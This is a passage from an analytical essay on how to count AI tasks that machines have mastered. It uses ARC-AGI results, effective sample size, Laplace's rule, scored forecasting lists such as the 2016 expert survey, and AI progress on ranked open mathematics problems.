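A recent series of tests shows how hard it can be to count fallen tasks. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, works out the hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, runs it and its successors. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that version 1 held for five years, until OpenAI's reasoning models began to make progress in 2024. Version 2, announced in March 2025, has larger grids and more complicated rules. Version 3, announced in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so a player must discover both the rules and the goal.

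ARC Prize published nearly all of the scores below, including those in ARC Prize (2025), ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the perfect score.

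| Version | Date | Model | Score | Score with adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | – |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| 3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
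| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last column reflects a dispute about the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and condenses older parts of a long conversation. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, did so badly. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that only a standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies.

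ARC Prize now publishes both results. It says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which would mean that version 3 has not quite fallen. But people who play the games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted setup seems closer to human conditions in that respect. Anyone recording a claim about such a test would need to choose the setup before seeing the scores.

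The human scores also differ depending on whether they describe individuals or groups. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each task in version 2 was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who attempted it. Kamradt puts the average person's score at 66 percent. A machine that scores 70 percent is therefore above the average person but well below what a group of people can do together.

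There is a good case for counting three falls. o3 did well on version 1 of ARC-AGI but failed almost completely on version 2, and models that had made progress on version 2 could do almost nothing on version 3. Each new version evidently required something the previous one did not. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", whereas the third requires an agent to adapt as it explores.

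But the same organisation designed all three around one idea, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and language models trained to reason overcame each of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on version 2 in that year's contest, where entrants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware. The best score was 91.25 percent, up from about 24 percent a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87 percent on version 2 and 76 percent on version 3 on the public leaderboards. Both of its results came from one openly available language model, although it needed a different procedure for each test. Because the three falls have so much in common, together they provide little more evidence than one would about whether an unrelated task will fall.

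The way ARC Prize chooses its tests also exaggerates how suddenly AI masters them. It would not have released version 3 if existing models had done well on it, so a score near zero at launch was almost guaranteed. The rise from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent within six months is remarkable, but it isn't a typical rate of progress, because tasks on which models already had middling scores would not have been chosen for version 3.

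The three versions may not count as refutations of AI-completeness claims at all. Kamradt said that version 1 measures learning within a limited domain and that passing it would not show AGI. ARC Prize said the same of version 3 at launch and again after GPT-6 Astra's result. So the makers never claimed that the tests required general intelligence, and some people consider the machines that passed them to be general.

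By Kamradt's broader standard, AGI will exist when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. As with the seat that keeps changing hands in the turnover example, one version of the test replaces another, while the broader claim that such problems still exist remains. ARC Prize is already considering tests of open-ended innovation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

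One of ARC Prize's expectations did fail outright. ARC Prize says it thought before the launch that machines would still need more moves than people to learn a new game. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels.

### When one method brings down many tasks

A single advance can make several tasks fall, even if different people named them for different reasons. Within a few years of 2012, engineers had used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, to make great advances in object recognition, speech recognition, translation and Go. Large language models, which also rely on deep learning, later learned to summarise documents, answer questions and write programs, without a separate invention for each.

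Three of the six entries on Togelius's list, AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3, used deep learning, and the last two differ mainly in size. Several results can even come from a single model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported perfect or near-perfect scores for the company's new model on a test of very hard mathematics, a cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-3.

Shared causes do not rescue any claim that a narrow system has refuted. If forty tasks fell to narrow systems, then forty claims were false, however few inventions it took. What shrinks is the evidence that those forty provide about a claim on another kind of task. Survey statisticians have a standard way to estimate the loss, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. The effective sample size is

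n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group. The average of n independent outcomes has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. When outcomes come in groups, each one also varies along with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would leave the average equally uncertain.

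If 40 fallen tasks form four groups of 10 and the correlation between outcomes within each group is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2, and the effective sample size is about 5. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 14. If the outcomes within each group always matched, it would be 4, one for each group.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and the real one can't be estimated from a list of fallen tasks alone. Correlation measures whether outcomes vary together, and every task on such a list has the same outcome. A researcher would also need to know which tasks each new method did not solve. By 2015, for example, deep learning could do a great deal of image recognition but could not yet hold a sensible conversation, so the correlation across everything people hoped it would do was well below 1.

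Grouping tasks can also strengthen a forecast that a new claim will fail. If the claim concerns a task much like nine that language models have just mastered, the high correlation within the group is a reason to expect the tenth to fall soon. The forty fallen tasks are weak evidence only about a task outside the reach of existing methods. Much of the disagreement between people who cite the tally and people who dismiss it is therefore about which kind of task the next one is.

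### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out, in the eighteenth century, a simple way to turn a record into a forecast. If something has happened in s of n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before the trials began, and that the same unknown rate applies to every trial, including the next. If 40 out of 40 independent tasks have fallen, the probability that the next will fall is 41/42, or about 98 percent. If shared causes reduce the 40 to an effective 5, it is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Using an effective sample size this way is only a rough shortcut, but it raises the chance that the next task will not fall from 1 in 42 to 1 in 7.

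Neither figure holds if the sample could include only fallen tasks. Laplace's rule works because a long unbroken run is unlikely unless the underlying rate is high. If half of all claims fell, the chance that 40 randomly chosen ones had all fallen would be about one in a trillion, so such a run would be strong evidence of a higher rate. But a list restricted to fallen tasks is an unbroken run whatever the rate, so it contains no usable trials. The rule then gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, which is the forecaster's starting assumption.

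The 40 fallen claims would count as evidence again if we knew how many claims people made in total. If the total were 60 and the outcomes were independent, Laplace's rule would give a chance of 41/62, or 66 percent, that another claim from the same period has fallen by now. If the total were 400, the chance would be 41/402, or 10 percent.

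## What do lists written before the outcome show?

Laplace's rule needs the total number of claims, including those that haven't failed, and a list written in advance supplies that total. If somebody writes down thirty tasks in 2016 and nobody removes any, then ten years later the list still includes the tasks machines mastered, those they didn't, and those nobody can score, so nobody has to remember them. Such a list can serve as a sampling frame, which is the full list from which statisticians draw a sample. For a fair base rate, people should choose the tasks without looking at outcomes, and somebody writing in 2016 couldn't have seen what machines did later.

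This protection lasts only while nobody changes the list. The State of AI Report never changes the wording of a prediction after publication, but the AI Forecast Ledger, as noted earlier, lost an open forecast between two issues. Writing a list early also doesn't correct for bias in how its writer chose the tasks, such as a preference for tasks that are easy to score.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

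Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry, beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2 and writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. In May and June 2016, they contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Each milestone went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents.

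The question was when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition in principle covers tasks that nobody has tried, because a laboratory's lack of interest doesn't make a task infeasible, but a scorer can usually see only what laboratories have done and published.

Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave its chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions of the question should produce the same forecasts, but the second often produced later dates. For an AI-written top-forty song, respondents put the chance within ten years at 50 percent in the first version and 27.5 percent in the second.

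In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023) scored the list for Rethink Priorities, using the first version of the question. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work, he compared what machines had publicly done by then with what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 15. The respondents had expected about 9.

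The ten tasks were grouping pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object, making video from a new angle, transcribing speech, sorting very long lists of numbers, writing simple Python code, answering three kinds of question, explaining moves in a game, and playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

To measure accuracy, Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

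Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the chance a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore then lengthened all their timelines by a factor of 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.27, and shortened them by the same factor, which worsened it to 0.29. On average, then, the researchers had the pace about right.

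The forecasts were less accurate about which milestones would be reached. Levermore rounded each forecast down to 10, 50 or 90 percent, or up to 10 if it was lower. This put 24 milestones at 10 percent, and the six of those that were reached account for more than 70 percent of the total penalty. Drawing straight lines between the forecast points, instead of rounding, gives nearly the same score. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave every milestone a 28 percent chance, would have scored 0.22.

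Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got a much worse score, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers did know something about which tasks were easier, but their forecasts scored only as well as those of someone who knew only how many tasks AI would achieve.

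Of the seven milestones to which the forecasters gave a chance of at least 50 but less than 90 percent, machines had missed four: StarCraft, the computer game Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. The six milestones that machines met unexpectedly were making video from a new angle, transcription, Python code, answering two kinds of question, and explaining moves in a game. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. A tally drawn mainly from one of these areas would have misrepresented the whole list.

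### A second scorer and a second survey

Alexander scored the same milestones later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. His first table marks eleven as reached: Levermore's ten plus writing a good high-school history essay. Two later tables omit video and transcription, which lowers the count to nine. The count therefore depends on judgement even when the list is fixed, though here it varies by only one or two.

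Alexander first found the 2016 forecasts remarkable. By his count, six median dates were too early and six too late, and hardly any were far off. He changed his mind after looking at Grace's 2022 repeat of the survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey in their 2022 and 2023 surveys, whether or not they thought machines had already done it. The researchers who answered in 2022 expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. All nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached came before the 2022 respondents' median dates, and the respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. The order they predicted for the tasks had almost no relation to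 the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no detailed view and chose a delay that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten years for a moderately difficult task. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected if respondents held to a fixed date and the six expected if they repeated a fixed delay. Grace and colleagues found a similar drift in the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, with 15 forecasts moving later and 3 earlier. If Alexander is right, the good score in 2016 was partly luck, because a stock answer of about seven years happened to work well that year. A single accurate list is therefore weak evidence that the same people's next list will be accurate.

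### The list in December 2026

Both scorings are more than three years old. In survival analysis terms, the tasks still unsolved then are censored in 2023, meaning that the scorings don't show whether AI has solved them since.

The largest miss on the list is the milestone of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Levermore's table gives a median forecast of 35 years, and Grace and colleagues, who combined both versions of the question, give 33.8. Even a 10 percent chance was forecast to be 15 years away, in 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human score was 90. The 2022 respondents deserve some credit for moving their median for this milestone from 2051 to 2027.

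A harder mathematical milestone required machines to routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for today's top journals, and to come up with the theorems themselves. In Levermore's table, the median forecast in 2016 was 50 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. That meets the hardest part of the milestone, but people had posed most of those problems, so it is less clear that machines can come up with such theorems themselves.

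Games are difficult to score for a different reason, which is that the results don't quite match the milestones. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games that researchers normally use, yet neither Levermore nor Alexander counted "all Atari games" as achieved, perhaps because Atari's console had hundreds of games. Another milestone asked for novice-level play at a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes of practice. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished the game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, but that doesn't test fast learning. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 games is closer to what the milestone describes, although those games are small and come from one designer.

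The State of AI Report counts as correct its forecast that an AI-generated song would enter the charts. The 2016 milestone was stricter because it required the song to reach the US top forty and the system to produce the complete song as audio.

Neither 2023 scorer counted any of the three physical tasks as achieved. Respondents in 2016 had given median forecasts of 5.5 years for folding laundry and 10 years each for assembling any LEGO set and for beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. The laundry task requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee, so a film of a robot slowly folding a shirt doesn't show that the task has been achieved. A new scorer might start with the race, because Beijing has held half-marathons for humanoid robots since 2025.

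| Status | Milestones | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by February 2023, according to Levermore | The ten named earlier | 10 |
| Reached on later evidence | High-school essay; Putnam competition | 2 |
| Doubtful | Research mathematics; translating as well as an amateur; reading aloud like a voice actor; recognising an object from one labelled picture; playing a random new game; all Atari games; top-forty song; song in a given artist's style | 8 |
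| Left standing by both scorers in 2023 | Translating a newly discovered language; learning a language from subtitled films; telephone banking; Go with no more practice than a person; StarCraft; Angry Birds; Atari in twenty minutes; laundry; five-kilometre race; LEGO; best-selling novel; working out the laws of a virtual world | 12 |

Current models translate, read aloud and recognise objects well enough that a strict scorer might pass them. But the milestones require particular tests, such as whether an expert listener can tell the voice from an actor's, and everyday use doesn't show whether the models would pass them.

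On this reckoning, machines have clearly reached 12 of the 32 milestones, or 38 percent. Counting all the doubtful ones raises the figure to 20, or 63 percent, and any unnoticed success among the last twelve would raise it further. The 2016 forecasts imply about 18 or 19 by mid-2026, again assuming straight lines between the forecast points. Levermore counted 10 in six and a half years, which is a rate of about 5.6 percent of the remaining milestones a year. At that rate, machines would have reached 14 or 15 by now. Both estimates fall within the range of 12 to 20, so the list as a whole doesn't show that the researchers' 2016 forecasts were too slow or too fast, although they were wrong by decades about the Putnam competition.

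### Hofstadter's ten speculations

Hofstadter's remark about chess also comes from a complete list, the "Ten Questions and Speculations" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but writers rarely quote the other nine.

| Question | Hofstadter's answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Will a program ever write beautiful music? | Yes, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours | Unscorable |
| Will programmers put emotions into a machine explicitly? | No; emotions will arise indirectly from how the mind is organised | Unresolved |
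| Will a thinking computer add fast? | Perhaps not | Unscorable |
| Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone? | Not programs that only play chess | Refuted |
| Could someone make a program smarter, or keener on baseball, by changing a few stored values? | No | Unresolved |
| Could someone tune a program to act like you, or like me? | No; it will have a stable personality | Unresolved |
| Will an AI program have a "heart"? | We will never see deeply enough into it to find only trivial operations | Unscorable |
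| Will AI programs become superintelligent? | He doesn't know | No claim |
| Will AI programs differ from people? | Probably more than most people differ from each other | Unscorable |
| Will building one teach us what intelligence and consciousness are? | Sort of | Unscorable |

The chess item is the only one that a narrow system has clearly refuted. The failure rate is one out of one among settled items and one out of ten across the whole list. Neither rate is much evidence about Hofstadter's judgement. Chess was the easiest item to refute because it has an opponent and a rule for who wins. Hedging or vagueness kept half of the items from being refuted, so their survival isn't evidence that they were right.

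The three unresolved items concern what an intelligent program would be like, so their status depends on whether today's language models count as intelligent in Hofstadter's sense. If they do, two of the items look wrong. Language models imitate different people on request. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers strengthened a single pattern of activity inside one of their models, and the model then brought almost every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. That comes close to making a program keener on baseball, although the pattern was spread over many stored values rather than a few.

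Music is the hardest item to classify. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and mistook the one by EMI, a narrow program by David Cope, for real Bach. EMI refuted Hofstadter's speculation if beautiful music is whatever a knowledgeable audience accepts as Bach. But Hofstadter had allowed in advance for shallow imitations of earlier composers, and EMI worked by recombining fragments of their scores. EMI still disturbed him, and he wrote about it at length.

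Only the speculations about music and chess are claims that a task needs something like a whole human mind. The list therefore contains two AI-completeness claims, which is too few for a base rate. One has been refuted, and the other either has been refuted or can't be scored.

### Are forecasters usually too slow?

Todd thinks that nearly everyone underestimated AI in the eighteen months before October 2026. He says the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events) underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He includes himself among those who underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more than most people expected, but AI scored 94 percent by September.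 Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. But Todd and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Some of Todd's comparisons come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well different groups predict. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's forecasts for the 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes four times out of five. The longest horizon in spring 2026 was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to its results, and Todd says the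 horizon reached three hours in April.

Forecasters were further off in an earlier tournament that the institute held in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The timing of Todd's review makes forecasters appear to have underestimated progress by somewhat more than they did. He was writing in October, and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. This creates early-resolution bias, because only forecasts that were too low can be proved wrong before their deadline. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, which he suspects is too optimistic, is still open for that reason. But the bias can't explain a gap as wide as the one on FrontierMath, and it doesn't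 affect the comparisons for the end of 2025, which were already complete.

Other advance lists missed in the opposite direction, by predicting too much progress. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI progresses very fast. Two of its co-authors graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that its numerical measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of forecasts made at the start of 2025. Respondents expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best result was 80.9 percent. Their forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, was slightly too low, at 1.1 against a result of 1.13.

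The direction of the error also depends on what a list covers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clearly resolved by June 2023. Forecasts on these showed no overall bias toward fast or slow progress, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They would have looked too cautious on a list of benchmarks alone, and the reverse on a list of the other measures. Todd's comparisons rely heavily on benchmarks and revenue.

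Prieto doubts that all of the other measures are very informative about AI. Some were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the largest misses on computing came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips. He was about 80 percent confident that the bias on benchmarks was real.

The tournament's forecasters did not do especially well, even with prize money on offer. On average, they scored 0.70 bits better than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, compared with 2.17 bits for similar questions across Metaculus. About 70 percent of their forecasts beat that baseline. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, replied that the 70 percent figure sounds worse than it is. Even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice beats an even spread across the possible totals only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals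 sometimes come up.

*Hurtling through 2026* is closer in form to a list of AI-completeness claims, because it names particular tasks. In January 2026 its author chose five that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance, so the expected total was five. Here is how they stood on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
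|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player after 50 hours: not done |
| Organising | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: not yet | Film that could pass at a festival: not yet |
| Designing games | Two-hour visual novel: probably done | Ten-hour game of high quality: not done |
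| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: unclear |

The author concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. AI had clearly reached two and probably reached a third, and two more were unclear, so it had at most matched the total expected for the year with more than four months left. This somewhat supports the conclusion. But the author went back to the list because the mathematics prediction seemed to have failed, and anyone who checks a list just after a surprising success will tend to find progress ahead of schedule. January 2027 will be a better time to judge. The author also notes that some tasks were on the list because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

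A full list includes tasks that an AI could fail without anyone writing an article about it, such as organising a party or a wedding. The wedding stays on the list beside the Olympiad, with a comment that the incentive to automate such work is obvious and that poor reliability and judgement probably prevent it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of predictions since 1 January 2018. It covers self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and he intends to score it every New Year's Day until 2050. For each event, he predicts that it will happen by a given year, that it won't happen before a given year, or that it won't happen in his lifetime. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

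Brooks's long-range entries are one-sided in the same way as AI-completeness claims, since the robot dog prediction could count as a miss tomorrow but can't count as a success until 2048. But his list keeps unresolved entries visible and gives each one a year when it can be judged, although whether a robot "seems" faithful will still be a matter of opinion in 2048.

### When a task falls and what it needs

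Except for Hofstadter's, these lists cover when machines will do something, not whether doing it requires general intelligence. A researcher who forecast 35 years for the Putnam competition may have thought that it required general intelligence, or only that it was hard. The forecast would have been the same either way, so machines reaching the milestone early refutes the forecast but doesn't refute any AI-completeness claim.

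A list can therefore correct the sample and still leave the main question open. Pluribus, which reached the poker milestone, one of the ten that Levermore counted in February 2023, was plainly a narrow system. But according to Alexander, the judges credited ChatGPT with five of the others: sorting long lists, answering all three kinds of question, and explaining moves. ChatGPT did all five without a separate design for each.

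Suppose someone had claimed in 2016 that each of the 32 tasks required general intelligence. If ChatGPT counts as narrow, up to 10 of those claims (31 percent) had been refuted by February 2023. If it counts as general, at most 5 (16 percent) had been refuted, because a general system achieving the other five tasks is consistent with the claims. People who agree on when each task was achieved can therefore still differ by a factor of two on how many claims were refuted. The judges of the bet between Marcus and Brundage may rule on how general the successful systems are, but respondents to the 2016 survey were not asked about generality, and scoring the milestones later cannot show what they would have said.

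## What does mathematics show, where famous problems were named in advance?

The 2016 survey listed tasks before machines could do them, but its scorers needed judgement to decide what counted as success. Mathematics has older lists and stricter scoring. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians have since written down thousands of other open problems in exact terms. A proof or a disproof would settle most of them, and either could come at any time, whereas AI-completeness claims can be resolved in only one direction.

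A computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four checks: compiling every file, listing the axioms the theorems depend on, replaying every file through Lean's core checker, and running a second, independently written checker. All four finished without errors by the next day.

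A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. Rubinstein explains why for the Riemann proof. Four days after OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems.

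Some mathematicians and computer scientists think such checks don't test what matters. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) repeat an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. They compare the October release to industrial pollution. Their argument bears on whether AI has advanced mathematics as a human activity. An AI-completeness claim about a conjecture normally concerns only whether a machine can find a correct proof, and the checks are enough to settle that.

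### Thirty-two of the top hundred

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) measures how many important mathematical problems AI has solved. It ranks problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025. The most they resolved in any one year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008.

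The other 68 problems stay in the denominator. A list like Togelius's would have recorded 32 successes and nothing else.

| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Rate per problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Share of the group | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% a year | 5 | 50% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% a year | 4 | 20% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% a year | 23 | 33% | 57 times |
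| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% a year | 63 | 32% | 47 times |

If AI had the same chance of solving every problem, about 32 percent, it would on average have solved three of the top ten and six of the next twenty. It actually solved five and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Binder suggests that luck or extra effort might explain the high number in the top ten. Effort certainly varied. Binder's very uncertain estimates of computing costs are an average of $110 each for nine of the solved problems and $2.7 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

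Little evidence now supports the suggestion, made by some people earlier in 2026, that language models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with a single case. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both. The human figure rests on few cases, because at the historical rate mathematicians resolve only about 35 of 300 problems in a decade, so chance alone could move the difference by about fifteen percentage points. But Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release.

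### How long famous problems last

At Binder's historical rate, about 1 percent of the remaining open problems are solved each year, so roughly half are solved within 69 years and about 19 percent last for 167 years, as the Riemann hypothesis did. Its age was therefore only weak evidence that it was out of reach. These figures apply to problems that became prominent. Conjectures in general are probably solved sooner, because one that is proved within a year of its publication rarely attracts enough papers to enter such a ranking.

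A forecaster who used this rate in May 2026 would have expected about half a problem from the top 100 to be solved in the next six months. The actual number was almost 60 times as high. A sample that included every unsolved problem would have produced an equally wrong forecast, because the hazard rate had changed.

### Testing the ranking

Binder compiled the ranking after most of the results had come out. It is based on counts of mentions and does not use outcomes directly, as a sampling frame requires, but outcomes can still affect it. A solved problem attracts papers, so including papers from late 2026 in the count would push newly solved problems up the ranking. This would hardly matter for the Riemann hypothesis, which had decades of mentions, but it could matter near rank 300. Someone listing candidates in December is also more likely to think of a conjecture that was in the news in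 October. Freezing the candidates and the counts at the end of 2025 would remove these biases.

The entries are not independent either. Alpöge's proof also establishes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, so a ranking that listed the two hypotheses separately would count one argument as two resolutions. Less closely related problems can also share a method. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

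Any list of open problems leaves out most of the questions that mathematicians could ask. Tao (2026), a Fields Medal winner, gives the example of calculating the digit of pi at some enormous position. He writes that most possible questions are not worth attention, and that many are too easy or too impossible for anyone to learn from attempting them. Binder's method narrows the field further, because searching abstracts works best for problems with an exact statement and a settled name. The 32 percent figure is therefore an estimate for well-known conjectures, not for mathematical work as a whole.

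A second ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), gives a rough check on the first. Language models compared pairs of problems and judged which was more important. ProofAtlas keeps solved problems at their original ranks, so they stay in the count. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release covered 90 of the 500, or 18 percent. That is well below Binder's 32 percent, but the 18 percent counts one company's results on one day, and the Riemann proof came six weeks later.

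### Counting the failed attempts

Neither ranking shows how many of the standing problems AI systems had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* is more informative. It attributes the results to an internal model, and Leech and colleagues report that the company had given this model about 4,000 major open problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, about 9 percent. Since 63 percent of those results were full solutions, the rate for full solutions was about 6 percent. OpenAI had reported 45 percent in an earlier announcement. Leech and colleagues point out that the October results used far less computing per problem than the company's earlier work with thousands of agents, which may explain part of the difference.

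Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" when nobody discloses the failures. They chose 68 problems in advance from the 652 open problems on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems, and gave five AI systems $300 of computing for each problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none.

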